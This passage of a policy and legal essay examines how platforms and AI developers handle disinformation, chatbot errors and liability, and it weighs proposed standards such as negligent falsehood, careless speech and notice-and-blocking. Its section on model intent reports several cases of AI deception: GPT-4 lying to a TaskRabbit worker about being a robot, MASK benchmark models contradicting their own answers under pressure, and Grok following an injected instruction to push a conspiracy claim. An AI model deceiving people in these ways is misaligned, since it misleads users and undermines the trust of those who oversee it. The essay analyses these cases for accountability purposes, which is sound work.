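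Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy is "agnostic of content or ideology". It prohibits a foreign agent from using a network of fake local accounts to share even an accurate story about a factory closure, but it doesn't cover a false story about the factory that a local woman posts under her own name. Meta can therefore enforce the policy without deciding what is true, which is useful in politics, where half the audience may distrust its verdict.

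The rule still depends on intent, since the people running the network must aim to deceive Meta or its users. But they only need to deceive people about who they are, and need not know that any particular post is false. Deception about identity is much easier to prove than knowledge that a post is false. British police investigating a rumour about the Southport attack usually had only the post itself as evidence of what the poster believed, while a platform can see whether 40 supposed strangers log in from the same devices. Meta also no longer has to show that operators mainly sought to manipulate public debate, as its earlier definition required.

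In *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, Gleicher (2020) acknowledged grey areas between acceptable and deceptive behaviour. Volunteers promoting a cause can look a lot like a bot network. X lets real people organise to promote a cause and allows one person to run up to ten accounts for different purposes, but it forbids using several accounts to boost the same post.

Judging conduct also makes more sense than acting against content because AI made it. Corsi, Marino and Wong (2024) used notes written by users of X to find AI-generated media. Most of it was neither political nor malicious, although it included worrying deepfakes of politicians. Their method could find only media that users had annotated, so it probably missed both harmless images and convincing fakes.

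A rule against hiding one's identity doesn't cover people who sincerely spread a rumour under their own names. It also has little to do with model error, because a chatbot can invent a lawsuit even when its operator is openly identified.

### From fact-checkers to user-written notes

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, and it did so that April. Under the programme, independent organisations rated posts, and Meta labelled those rated false and showed them to fewer people. Meta's *How fact-checking works* named Community Notes as the replacement. Meta kept fact-checkers in many other countries.

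X already used the system. Volunteers write notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears publicly only when enough people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Under X's policy, notes do not lead to "removals, labels, or reduced distribution", and Meta's notes don't carry a penalty either.

Meta still removes wrong voting dates and dangerous health claims. The change affects the much larger number of posts that are false but not dangerous enough to remove. Demotion may have been one reason so few people saw the flagged vaccine links in Allen, Watts and Rand's study, so American users could now see more such posts.

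The notes are gentler on sincere posters. Someone who shares a false story believing it is true keeps their post and their audience, and their friends see the correction underneath. Neither system depended on the poster's motives, but ignoring intent is easier to justify when the only consequence is added context. Singapore's correction orders rest on similar reasoning, with the important difference that a minister writes the correction.

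The notes that appear seem to be accurate. Allen, Desai and colleagues (2024), in the medical journal *JAMA*, examined 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines on X and judged 97.5% of them entirely accurate. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated that a note reduced reposts by about 46% after it appeared, but by only about 12% over the post's whole life, because much of the sharing happened before the note appeared.

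Both studies looked mainly at notes that were published, but many proposed notes never appear because raters don't agree. Requiring agreement helps prevent a partisan group from taking over the system, but it may leave the most divisive falsehoods uncorrected. A wrong polling date should be less of a problem because people of any party can check it, though a note that takes a day to appear is little use on the eve of an election.

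The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, considered whether to extend Community Notes beyond the United States. It wanted Meta to keep collecting and publishing data on how notes work, including whether people were manipulating them. According to *Meta Oversight Board weighs cautious rollout of Community Notes*, a summary of its opinion, the Board doubted that notes could do much against harm if they appeared late or in small numbers. It also pointed out that notes depend on reliable information from elsewhere, so volunteers may have nothing good to cite in a data void, where such information is scarce.

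Notes work even less well for chatbots. When Grok replies publicly on X, someone can attach a note, but nobody else sees a wrong answer in a private chat, so the user would already have to suspect the mistake.

### Separate systems for deceptive users and model errors

AI developers look for deception much as the platforms do. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes automated systems and human review. OpenAI also publishes reports on the campaigns it finds. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, summarised the latest in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (October 2026).

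According to OpenAI, the Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators also used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of the resulting claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under the journalists' names. The Iranians' AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention. OpenAI banned the accounts.

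In both cases the fake identities would have been grounds for a ban even if every article had been true. This is coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* uses the same term. The threat reports are useful to other companies and to journalists, but outsiders see only the campaigns that OpenAI has detected and chosen to describe. A ban also doesn't retract a fake document.

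Developers use other methods to address their models' own errors. They test accuracy with sets of questions such as OpenAI's SimpleQA, and warn users that answers may be wrong. They also publish guidelines for how models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which includes honesty among its main values. Developers can use such guidelines to train models to admit uncertainty, but the guidelines don't set a maximum error rate.

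Usage policies bind the people who use a model, not the company that makes it. Anthropic requires any business that gives people medical or legal advice based on Claude's output to have a qualified person review it first, and makes the reviewer responsible for its accuracy. This rule is sensible for a clinic, but a patient who asks Claude directly gets an answer that no doctor has reviewed. OpenAI forbids customers from offering tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Scott Winters, the former pastor suing OpenAI, alleges that ChatGPT gave him such advice.

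Anthropic invites people to report inaccurate answers through a button in its products or by email, but its policy does not commit it to making corrections or set a deadline. An emailed report could still matter in court, because it would give the company notice of any specific false accusation it identified.

It is reasonable, up to a point, to have one system for reducing model errors through training and another for banning propagandists, because neither measure solves both problems. But the two systems produce very different public records. OpenAI's threat report describes particular campaigns, their methods and their reach. For model errors, developers usually publish overall test scores, which don't show which dangerous falsehoods a chatbot told the public, how many people saw them or how long a correction took. X's ten-day delay in correcting Grok's ballot errors became public because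 state officials complained.

### Who outside a company can enforce its rules?

A usage policy is part of a contract between a company and its users, so someone harmed by a hoax that a stranger wrote with ChatGPT generally can't sue OpenAI for failing to ban the stranger. The policies also give companies a lot of discretion over enforcement. Anthropic "may" warn, limit or suspend a suspected offender, and X says it "may not take action" on doubtful media. American regulators can pursue companies that break clear promises to consumers, but these terms hardly count as promises.

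The Oversight Board can overturn Meta's decisions about individual posts. Its advice on general policy, including its advice on notes, isn't binding.

Europeans have more legal protection because the Digital Services Act requires platforms to apply their own terms diligently, give reasons when they remove a post and allow an appeal. Auditors also check the commitments that very large services have made under the EU Code of Conduct. But the reasons platforms give can lack detail. The European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026), an entry in its public database, records that TikTok removed a video in 29 countries on 18 May 2026, the day someone uploaded it. The decision was fully automated. TikTok's explanation repeats its general rule, including that it applies "no matter the intent of the person posting it", but doesn't identify the false claim, so readers of the entry can't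 tell whether TikTok was right.

TikTok (2025) reported that automation finds and takes down more than 85% of the content it removes. Automated systems can match a video to a claim that fact-checkers have already debunked, but they are much less able to tell what the person posting it believed. A platform that relies on automation therefore has a practical reason to ignore intent, apart from the argument that errors and deliberate falsehoods do equal harm.

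Independent testers can put pressure on AI developers, but they risk breaking the developers' rules. OpenAI's policy prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic forbids bypassing its safeguards without permission. Asking a chatbot when an election takes place surely breaks neither rule. The malicious prompts in NewsGuard's audits, some of which included instructions for bypassing safeguards, might break both. A developer could therefore cut off an auditor for checking whether its ban on disinformation works. An exemption for good-faith audits would fix this, as long as auditors did not publish the propaganda they generated.

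For model errors, people outside the company have somewhat more power because they don't have to rely on its policies. Wolf River can sue for defamation, and Arve Hjalmar Holmen can complain to a data protection regulator. But both have to fit their cases into laws that predate chatbots. Nobody gains a right to compensation just because a developer scores badly on its own accuracy test or releases a model that ignores its behaviour guidelines.

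### Grok's "white genocide" replies

On 14 May 2025, Grok's account on X began answering unrelated questions with replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. The phrase refers to a conspiracy theory that white South Africans, especially farmers, are the victims of an organised extermination campaign. One user who asked about a baseball player's salary got a reply about the supposed genocide. Some replies described the claim as debated, while in others Grok said its creators had instructed it to accept the claim as real.

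xAI, which makes Grok, announced the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before it sees a user's question. The change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in breach of xAI's internal policies. The company did not name the person or explain the motive.

A user who asked about baseball could not tell Grok's answer apart from an ordinary hallucination. But it was not a model error in the usual sense, because Grok was following an instruction that someone had deliberately written. If that person sincerely believed that a genocide was taking place, it was not disinformation either, because they did not knowingly spread a falsehood.

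None of the rules and tests described above was designed for a case like Grok's. Grok's account was clearly labelled and was not part of a coordinated network, so the rules on fake accounts and coordination did not apply. X's rule on misleading media doesn't cover ordinary text. Usage policies govern customers, but the person responsible was presumably an employee. Accuracy tests before a model's release can't catch an instruction that someone adds later.

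The closest comparison is with coordinated inauthentic behaviour, although only one account was involved. The person used a chatbot whose answers people took to be its own, and hid their part in what it wrote. That concealment is easier to prove than what the person believed about South Africa, and it is wrong even if they were sincere.

Intent matters less for judging xAI. In February 2025 one of its co-founders blamed another employee for an unapproved instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. By May the company knew that one person could change the instructions without proper review. A court could find the company negligent regardless of the motives of the person behind the second change. But a plaintiff would need to have suffered a loss the law recognises, and a baseball fan who read an irrelevant reply probably had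 not.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and set up a team to monitor answers around the clock. These are good measures, but they protect the company's control over Grok more than they protect users. If xAI's managers had approved the same instruction, it would have broken no rule against unauthorised changes, and the replies would have been just as misleading.

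Publishing the prompts also lets anyone read and object to instructions that xAI approved. Outsiders still can't confirm that Grok is using the published text, or see changes that xAI makes in training. The European Commission can demand internal documents, as it did from Microsoft over Bing. If it asked X for the record of changes to Grok's instructions, it could find out who wrote and who approved each change. That would be far better evidence of intent than anyone has for most false answers.

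## Proposals for standards that do not depend on intent

Internal records could show who approved an instruction to Grok, but an ordinary hallucination leaves no such record because nobody chose the false sentence. Several groups of scholars have therefore proposed rules under which an AI company's intentions don't matter, or matter much less. Some of these rules would apply to the answers a model gives, and others to how its developer built it and handled complaints.

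### Judging the answers

The earliest of these proposals, *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), predates ChatGPT. It would require AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The paper's example is a sales chatbot that tells customers its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when the hats block only one kind. An adjudicator would ask other sales chatbots the same question. If nearly all of them gave a more accurate answer or said they didn't know, the claim would be negligent.

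The adjudicator would ignore how capable the chatbot was, since otherwise a company could excuse errors by releasing a weak model. The standard would rise as the technology improved. Certifying bodies would also test systems before release.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that if every chatbot in a field makes the same mistake, none of them looks negligent by comparison. That could easily happen, because nearly all the popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined reward guessing. Adjudicators could build a more careful system to compare with, but they would have to decide how careful it should be.

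The proposal sets a standard of truthfulness rather than honesty. Under it, a system is truthful if its statements are true, and honest if it states only what it believes. Honesty is harder to check, though it sounds like the fairer demand, because someone would have to find out what a model believes, and a developer could prevent that by building a system nobody can interpret. Training a system to be honest while rewarding it for a useful falsehood might also teach it to believe the falsehood. And a product made of several models could pass a test of honesty while stating falsehoods, as a company could if its spokesperson sincerely repeated what her colleagues knew to be untrue.

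The rule would also apply to planted propaganda. Repeating a falsehood would not be negligent if there was good reason to trust its source. A developer whose chatbot took the story of the dead Danish pilot from an obscure copying site would not have that excuse, whatever the site's owners intended.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, worry more about answers that are subtly wrong, one-sided or overconfident than about blatant inventions. They call such answers "careless speech". A careless answer must respond to a factual question in a way that a reasonable reader would take as fact, and must have a defect such as missing context, no sign of uncertainty or a reference that doesn't support the claim.

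The immediate harm is that a reader is misinformed, often without noticing. Wachter and colleagues also expect a slower harm, in which common views crowd out minority ones because models favour whatever appears most often in their training text, and later models are trained on that output. Safety rules can make this worse if they stop a model from discussing a genocide.

European law contains few duties to tell the truth, and most of them bind particular professions, sectors or public bodies. In American law, those who publish information likewise owe strangers no general duty of accuracy. Wachter and colleagues therefore propose a new duty for developers to minimise careless speech. According to the University of Oxford (2024), where they work, developers would be open about a model's training data and limits, explain how they fine-tuned it, and build fact-checking and confidence scores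 into its answers.

This duty would cover answers that a ban on falsehoods misses, such as a bare "yes" when someone asks whether a doctor died after his vaccination. But it is vague, and Wachter and colleagues concede that people can justifiably disagree about whether a particular answer is careless. They also believe that language models will inevitably produce some careless speech, so a regulator could hardly fine a company for each instance. It could check whether a chatbot shows its sources and its level of confidence, so the proposal works better as a list of required features than as a rule about individual answers.

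### Judging the design

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they gave an employee's work to an AI program. They reason that much of the law depends on what someone intended, and AI programs don't have intentions as people do, so a company might otherwise escape liability by making that substitution.

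When courts can't observe people's intentions, they can treat people as having intended the foreseeable results of their actions, or they can ignore intent and ask whether people behaved reasonably. Ayres and Balkin would use both methods for AI and place the duty on the people and companies that design, train and deploy it.

For false accusations, one proposal compares a language model to a badly designed product, not to a careless journalist. Developers would have to choose training material carefully, test for and filter defamatory output, and keep fixing new problems. A warning wouldn't excuse a bad design. If one company trained the model, another adapted it and a third offered it to the public, each would be responsible for its own part.

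The standard would be reasonable care, even where the law now requires knowledge or recklessness. Mark Walters would not have had to prove actual malice, but he would still have needed evidence of what OpenAI should have done differently. Intent would still matter for users. Someone who designs a prompt to get defamatory material about a public figure, whether or not the material is true, would count as acting with actual malice.

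Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, argue that the current rules make it legally safer for developers not to check their models' output. A developer whose staff review and correct the output learns which falsehoods the model produces, and a plaintiff could later use that knowledge to show fault. They would therefore drop state of mind from defamation claims over AI output and hold a developer liable only if it had not followed standard practices for reducing false statements. Companies that followed an agreed list of practices would have a safe harbour, so such claims against them would fail.

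A safe harbour gives developers certainty, but its effect depends on who writes the list of standard practices. If the largest companies write it, the list may only describe what they already do. It would also need frequent revision. For example, one practice suggested in 2023 was that search engines shouldn't rely purely on generated text, and AI search products now routinely retrieve web pages first.

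In The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, Volokh suggests a more specific precaution. He asked ChatGPT which American law professors had been convicted of crimes, and it named a real professor and mentioned plagiarism allegations against him. When Volokh asked for details, ChatGPT withdrew the claim. He argues that if a follow-up question exposes the error, a company could reasonably have the system ask that question itself before it shows anyone an accusation.

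He also noticed that OpenAI's 100-page account of GPT-4 discussed hate speech and self-harm but never mentioned libel, defamation or reputation. A company that has never considered such an obvious risk will struggle to show that it took reasonable care.

Most of these proposals may not require new legislation. *Care for Chatbots* (Wills, 2024) finds that the alternatives scholars have proposed are not plainly better than existing negligence law, which treats software as a tool that somebody uses. But existing law can't help public figures in the United States, because the actual malice requirement comes from the First Amendment. Unless the Supreme Court decides that the requirement does not protect AI companies, public figures would have to rely on complaints.

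### Acting on complaints

Volokh's main proposal, "notice-and-blocking," keeps the requirement of actual malice and uses a complaint to meet it. As The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* explains, the company would keep a table of claims that people had shown to be false. Software would check each answer against the table before the user saw it, so the company would not have to retrain the model.

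Such a filter would block some accurate sentences and miss some reworded falsehoods, so Volokh would require only reasonable steps. A company that claimed even these steps were impossible would have to prove it. He doubts that many could, given that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score near the top 10%. He is also inclined to excuse companies from investigating when a credible source has made an accusation and the accused denies it. Companies would mostly have to act on things that are easy to check, such as quotations that appear nowhere or a criminal case that doesn't exist.

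Henderson and colleagues see less use for notice. A chatbot composes a new answer each time, so there is often nothing to take down, and they would apply notice mainly to errors that persist. They also worry about false complaints. People have invented lawsuits and court judgments to persuade internet companies to remove information they disliked, and could do the same to AI companies. Requiring a link to an official record would make this harder, but it wouldn't help someone whom a chatbot had accused of something that no public record covers.

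| Proposal | Intent | Scale | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues: no negligent falsehoods | Irrelevant | Matters in testing, where the frequency of errors counts | Central, though uncertain claims are allowed if the system hedges them |
| Wachter and colleagues: less careless speech | Irrelevant | The main reason for the duty, since small harms add up | Weak, because a true but one-sided answer can be careless |
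| Ayres and Balkin: reasonable care | Replaced for companies, kept for people who publish the output | More users mean more harm to prevent | Strong for defamation, which requires a false statement |
| Henderson and colleagues: standard practices | Dropped for AI output | No special threshold | Strong for defamation |
| The Volokh Conspiracy: notice-and-blocking | Kept, with the complaint supplying knowledge | One complaint is enough | Strong, because genuine disputes are left out |

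### Can a model intend to deceive?

Most of these proposals treat intent as something only people have. Henderson and colleagues, for example, write that "AI doesn't 'intend' anything." If AI can have intent, some false answers may be deception by the model, which is neither model error nor human disinformation.

A functional account defines intent by how a system behaves, whether or not it is conscious. Evans and colleagues apply this approach to lying. They call a false statement an AI "lie" if the system selected it strongly for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. One can test for this by imagining different circumstances. Suppose a chatbot selling hats would praise the protection they offer whether or not they worked, but would stop if the claim no longer helped to sell them. The claim then depends on sales rather than facts. An invented birthday is different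 because one wrong date is no more useful than another.

This definition doesn't require the system to represent its own claim as false, though doing so is closer to what people usually mean by lying. There is some evidence that AI systems do this too. Henderson and colleagues recount a test in which an early version of GPT-4 got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment. According to OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the model had already written in its reasoning that it should hide being a robot and make up an excuse.

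*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren et al., 2025) used neutral questions to establish what a model would normally answer, then put the model in situations that gave it a reason to answer differently. Leading models often contradicted their normal answers under this pressure. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

This is better evidence of deception than a hallucination, because the models could produce the right answer and gave a different one. But people had created the pressure. If a company tells its chatbot to deny a fault in a product, and the chatbot complies while answering correctly elsewhere, the company is the obvious deceiver. The TaskRabbit excuse is harder to attribute to a person, since the system composed it to achieve a goal that didn't require lying.

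The philosophical objection is that producing a false sentence for a purpose doesn't amount to intending to deceive. On the traditional view, a person who intends to deceive believes one thing and wants someone else to believe another. A language model may have nothing stable enough to count as a belief, since a slight change in the wording of a question can reverse its answer. It may also be imitating the liars in its training text, as an actor can deliver a villain's lines without deceiving anyone.

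Evans and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought it reasonable to attribute beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. The objection is strong by that standard when a system gives a single odd answer. It is weaker when the system keeps adjusting its falsehoods to suit different listeners, because assuming that it is trying to hide something may then be the best way to predict what it will do next. Being able to predict its behaviour this way doesn't settle whether the system deserves blame.

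Courts may not need to settle whether an AI system can really have intentions. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) separates a system's legal status from the question of who answers for its conduct. It proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat that conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the system a legal person. Courts regularly attribute intentions to companies, which don't have minds of their own either.

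A company could blame its model's "intent", much as Air Canada seemed to blame its chatbot. Ayres and Balkin avoid this risk because the intentions they attribute to a program can only increase the responsibility of the people behind it. Their approach still assumes that a court can find those people. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who observes that AI agents sometimes act with no identifiable human in the responsible position. Older non-human legal persons, from Roman associations to modern companies, had officeholders whom a court could question or replace. A standard of reasonable care is useless for an agent without such an officeholder until the law requires somebody to take responsibility for the agent.

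### What would reasonable care require?

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand wrote that reasonable care requires a precaution if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. The test for defective products that Ayres and Balkin recommend similarly weighs risks against costs.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot gives a billion answers a year and that one in ten million is defamatory. That makes 100 defamatory answers. If each costs its victim $50,000 on average, the total loss is $5 million. A filter that costs $2 million a year would halve the errors, so

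harm prevented = 50 × $50,000 = $2.5 million

This is more than the filter costs, so a company that didn't use it would be negligent. A second filter at the same price that halved the remaining errors would prevent only $1.25 million of harm, so reasonable care wouldn't require it. The chatbot would still defame 50 people a year, and the company would owe them nothing.

Under strict liability the company would buy the same single filter, because $2 million plus $2.5 million in compensation is less than $5 million. But it would now have to compensate the 50 remaining victims. Under an intent test the company would owe nothing with or without the filter, so buying it would only add expense.

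The calculation for the filter requires only a rough estimate of how often errors occur and how much harm they cause, so nobody has to predict whom the chatbot will accuse. Developers may argue that the system is too complex for them to have foreseen a particular error. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about injuries caused by AI agents, rejects this sort of argument because it puts responsibility in the wrong place.

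However, small changes in the figures can reverse the result.

| What changes | Harm prevented | Cost of the filter | Does care require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2.5 million | $2 million | Yes |
| The court counts only $15,000 of each victim's loss | $750,000 | $2 million | No |
| The filter also blocks a million accurate answers, worth 60 cents each to users | $2.5 million | $2.6 million | No |
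| The chatbot gives a tenth as many answers | $250,000 | $2 million | No |

The filter stops being worthwhile when the average loss falls below $40,000. If more than a fifth of the real loss goes unmeasured, a court will wrongly conclude that the company didn't need the filter. This could easily happen. Jotwell describes a person who learns from a friend that a chatbot makes a false accusation about them, but doesn't know which neighbours or colleagues have seen it. Such a person will struggle to prove any loss. The review concludes that it is more reasonable to fear too little liability than too much.

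Courts could reduce the problem by estimating the harm to everyone the filter would protect, including people who can't sue. But a company deciding how much to spend will look at what it expects to pay, which depends on the victims who sue. Chat logs could help because they may show how many users received an accusation, and courts could order companies to disclose that number. Legislators could also set a fixed payment for each proven error, as American telephone law does for illegal calls like Steve Kramer's.

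Careless speech is even harder to include in the calculation. If a billion slightly misleading answers each caused a tenth of a cent of harm, the total would be $1 million, but no individual would notice the loss and no court could confirm the figure. Having a regulator require particular features is a more promising response to this kind of harm than lawsuits.

### Who would decide what is true?

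Any body that judges answers has to decide what is true, and recent American disputes show how quickly people suspect it of bias. In July 2026 the digital rights group EFF (2026) opposed a policy statement on AI proposed by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. EFF called the statement a prior restraint based on viewpoint and argued that language models are not objective representations of truth. The International Center for Law & Economics, citing John Stuart Mill, told the commission that a censored opinion may be true, or partly true, and that even true opinions need to be challenged. FIRE, a free speech group, attacks a New York chatbot bill because it would let the government punish speech the government considers false.

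Evans and colleagues anticipated this objection. On questions that the evidence doesn't settle, such as how minimum wages affect employment, they would penalise only overconfidence. A chatbot could suggest that the Earth is flat if it added that almost every scientist disagrees. Adjudicators would treat many of their rulings as provisional and publish detailed reasons in at least some cases. Evans and colleagues still see a serious risk that political interests could capture an adjudicating body and use it for censorship or propaganda.

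Their answer is only partly convincing. How confident a chatbot should be about the effect of minimum wages is nearly as contested as the effect itself, and an adjudicator with political views could punish the other side's claims as overconfident. Like Singapore's correction orders, the rule would be much safer if limited to claims that public records can settle. But it would then do less than Evans and colleagues hope, since they want truthful AI to improve public debate as well as prevent particular injuries.

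Wachter and colleagues want a public process, partly to prevent a few companies from controlling what counts as true. Scimex's *Transparency needed to tackle lying AI* reports that they would use transparency and public involvement to do this. Their criticism of the present arrangement is fair, but they also want to protect minority accounts from the most common view, and a democratic process may favour the majority too. Publishing which sources a model relies on would be less risky than having the public vote on what it should treat as true.

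The design-based proposals largely avoid this problem. In a defamation case, a court only has to decide whether one damaging claim was false and whether the company took reasonable precautions.

### Lost answers and smaller companies

Ayres and Balkin argue that a design-based rule wouldn't chill speech in the usual sense, because a computer program has no liberty to protect and can't self-censor out of fear. Concern about self-censorship shaped both the actual malice rule and *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a Supreme Court case about online threats.

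The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* describes how a company that feared lawsuits might limit answers that name real people. A reporter usually knows whether a story concerns a public official, and can write more freely if it does. A model may not reliably make that distinction, so the company might soften the model's answers about politicians as well as private citizens. Henderson and colleagues fear systems that produce only favorable statements about people, or that withhold true information about a sexual predator.

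Ayres and Balkin reply that readers' interests don't lower the standard, because courts don't excuse someone who defames a public figure with actual malice because readers might want the story. But a speaker with actual malice is already at fault, and Ayres and Balkin don't answer the worry that caution under a negligence standard will remove true statements along with false ones. A better reply is to count lost accurate answers as a harm, as in the table above, where they were enough to make the filter unreasonable. Courts would have to take that loss seriously even though the people who miss out on an accurate answer are never in the courtroom.

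Some opponents of liability appeal to free speech principles. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) warns against relaxing those principles in response to tragic chatbot cases. Volokh thinks AI output deserves as much protection as *The New York Times*, but newspapers can still be liable for libel. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, also accepts that chatbots' false statements can have legal consequences. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory* considers what may be the best argument for complete immunity, that AI gives people a useful first attempt at research, which they can then check. But few people click through to the sources, so many treat the first attempt as the final answer.

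Liability may also favour large companies. Volokh points out that OpenAI had raised over $10 billion by 2023 and could afford lawyers, insurance and an occasional defeat, while a new competitor might be unable to get insurance at all. The negligence calculation itself can require less of small companies. A company whose chatbot had a tenth of the traffic wouldn't need the $2 million filter, because the filter would prevent only $250,000 of harm. But the company might have to pay experts to prove this in court, and their fees wouldn't fall in proportion to its traffic.

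A safe harbour would reduce those legal costs if small companies could afford the practices on the list. Small companies could also rent a filter from a larger company, which would protect more people but make the small companies more dependent on their biggest rivals. Without an arrangement like these, someone falsely accused in the output of a small company's chatbot could lose as much as Wolf River's owners say they did, and still have no legal claim because the precaution that would have helped was too expensive for the company.
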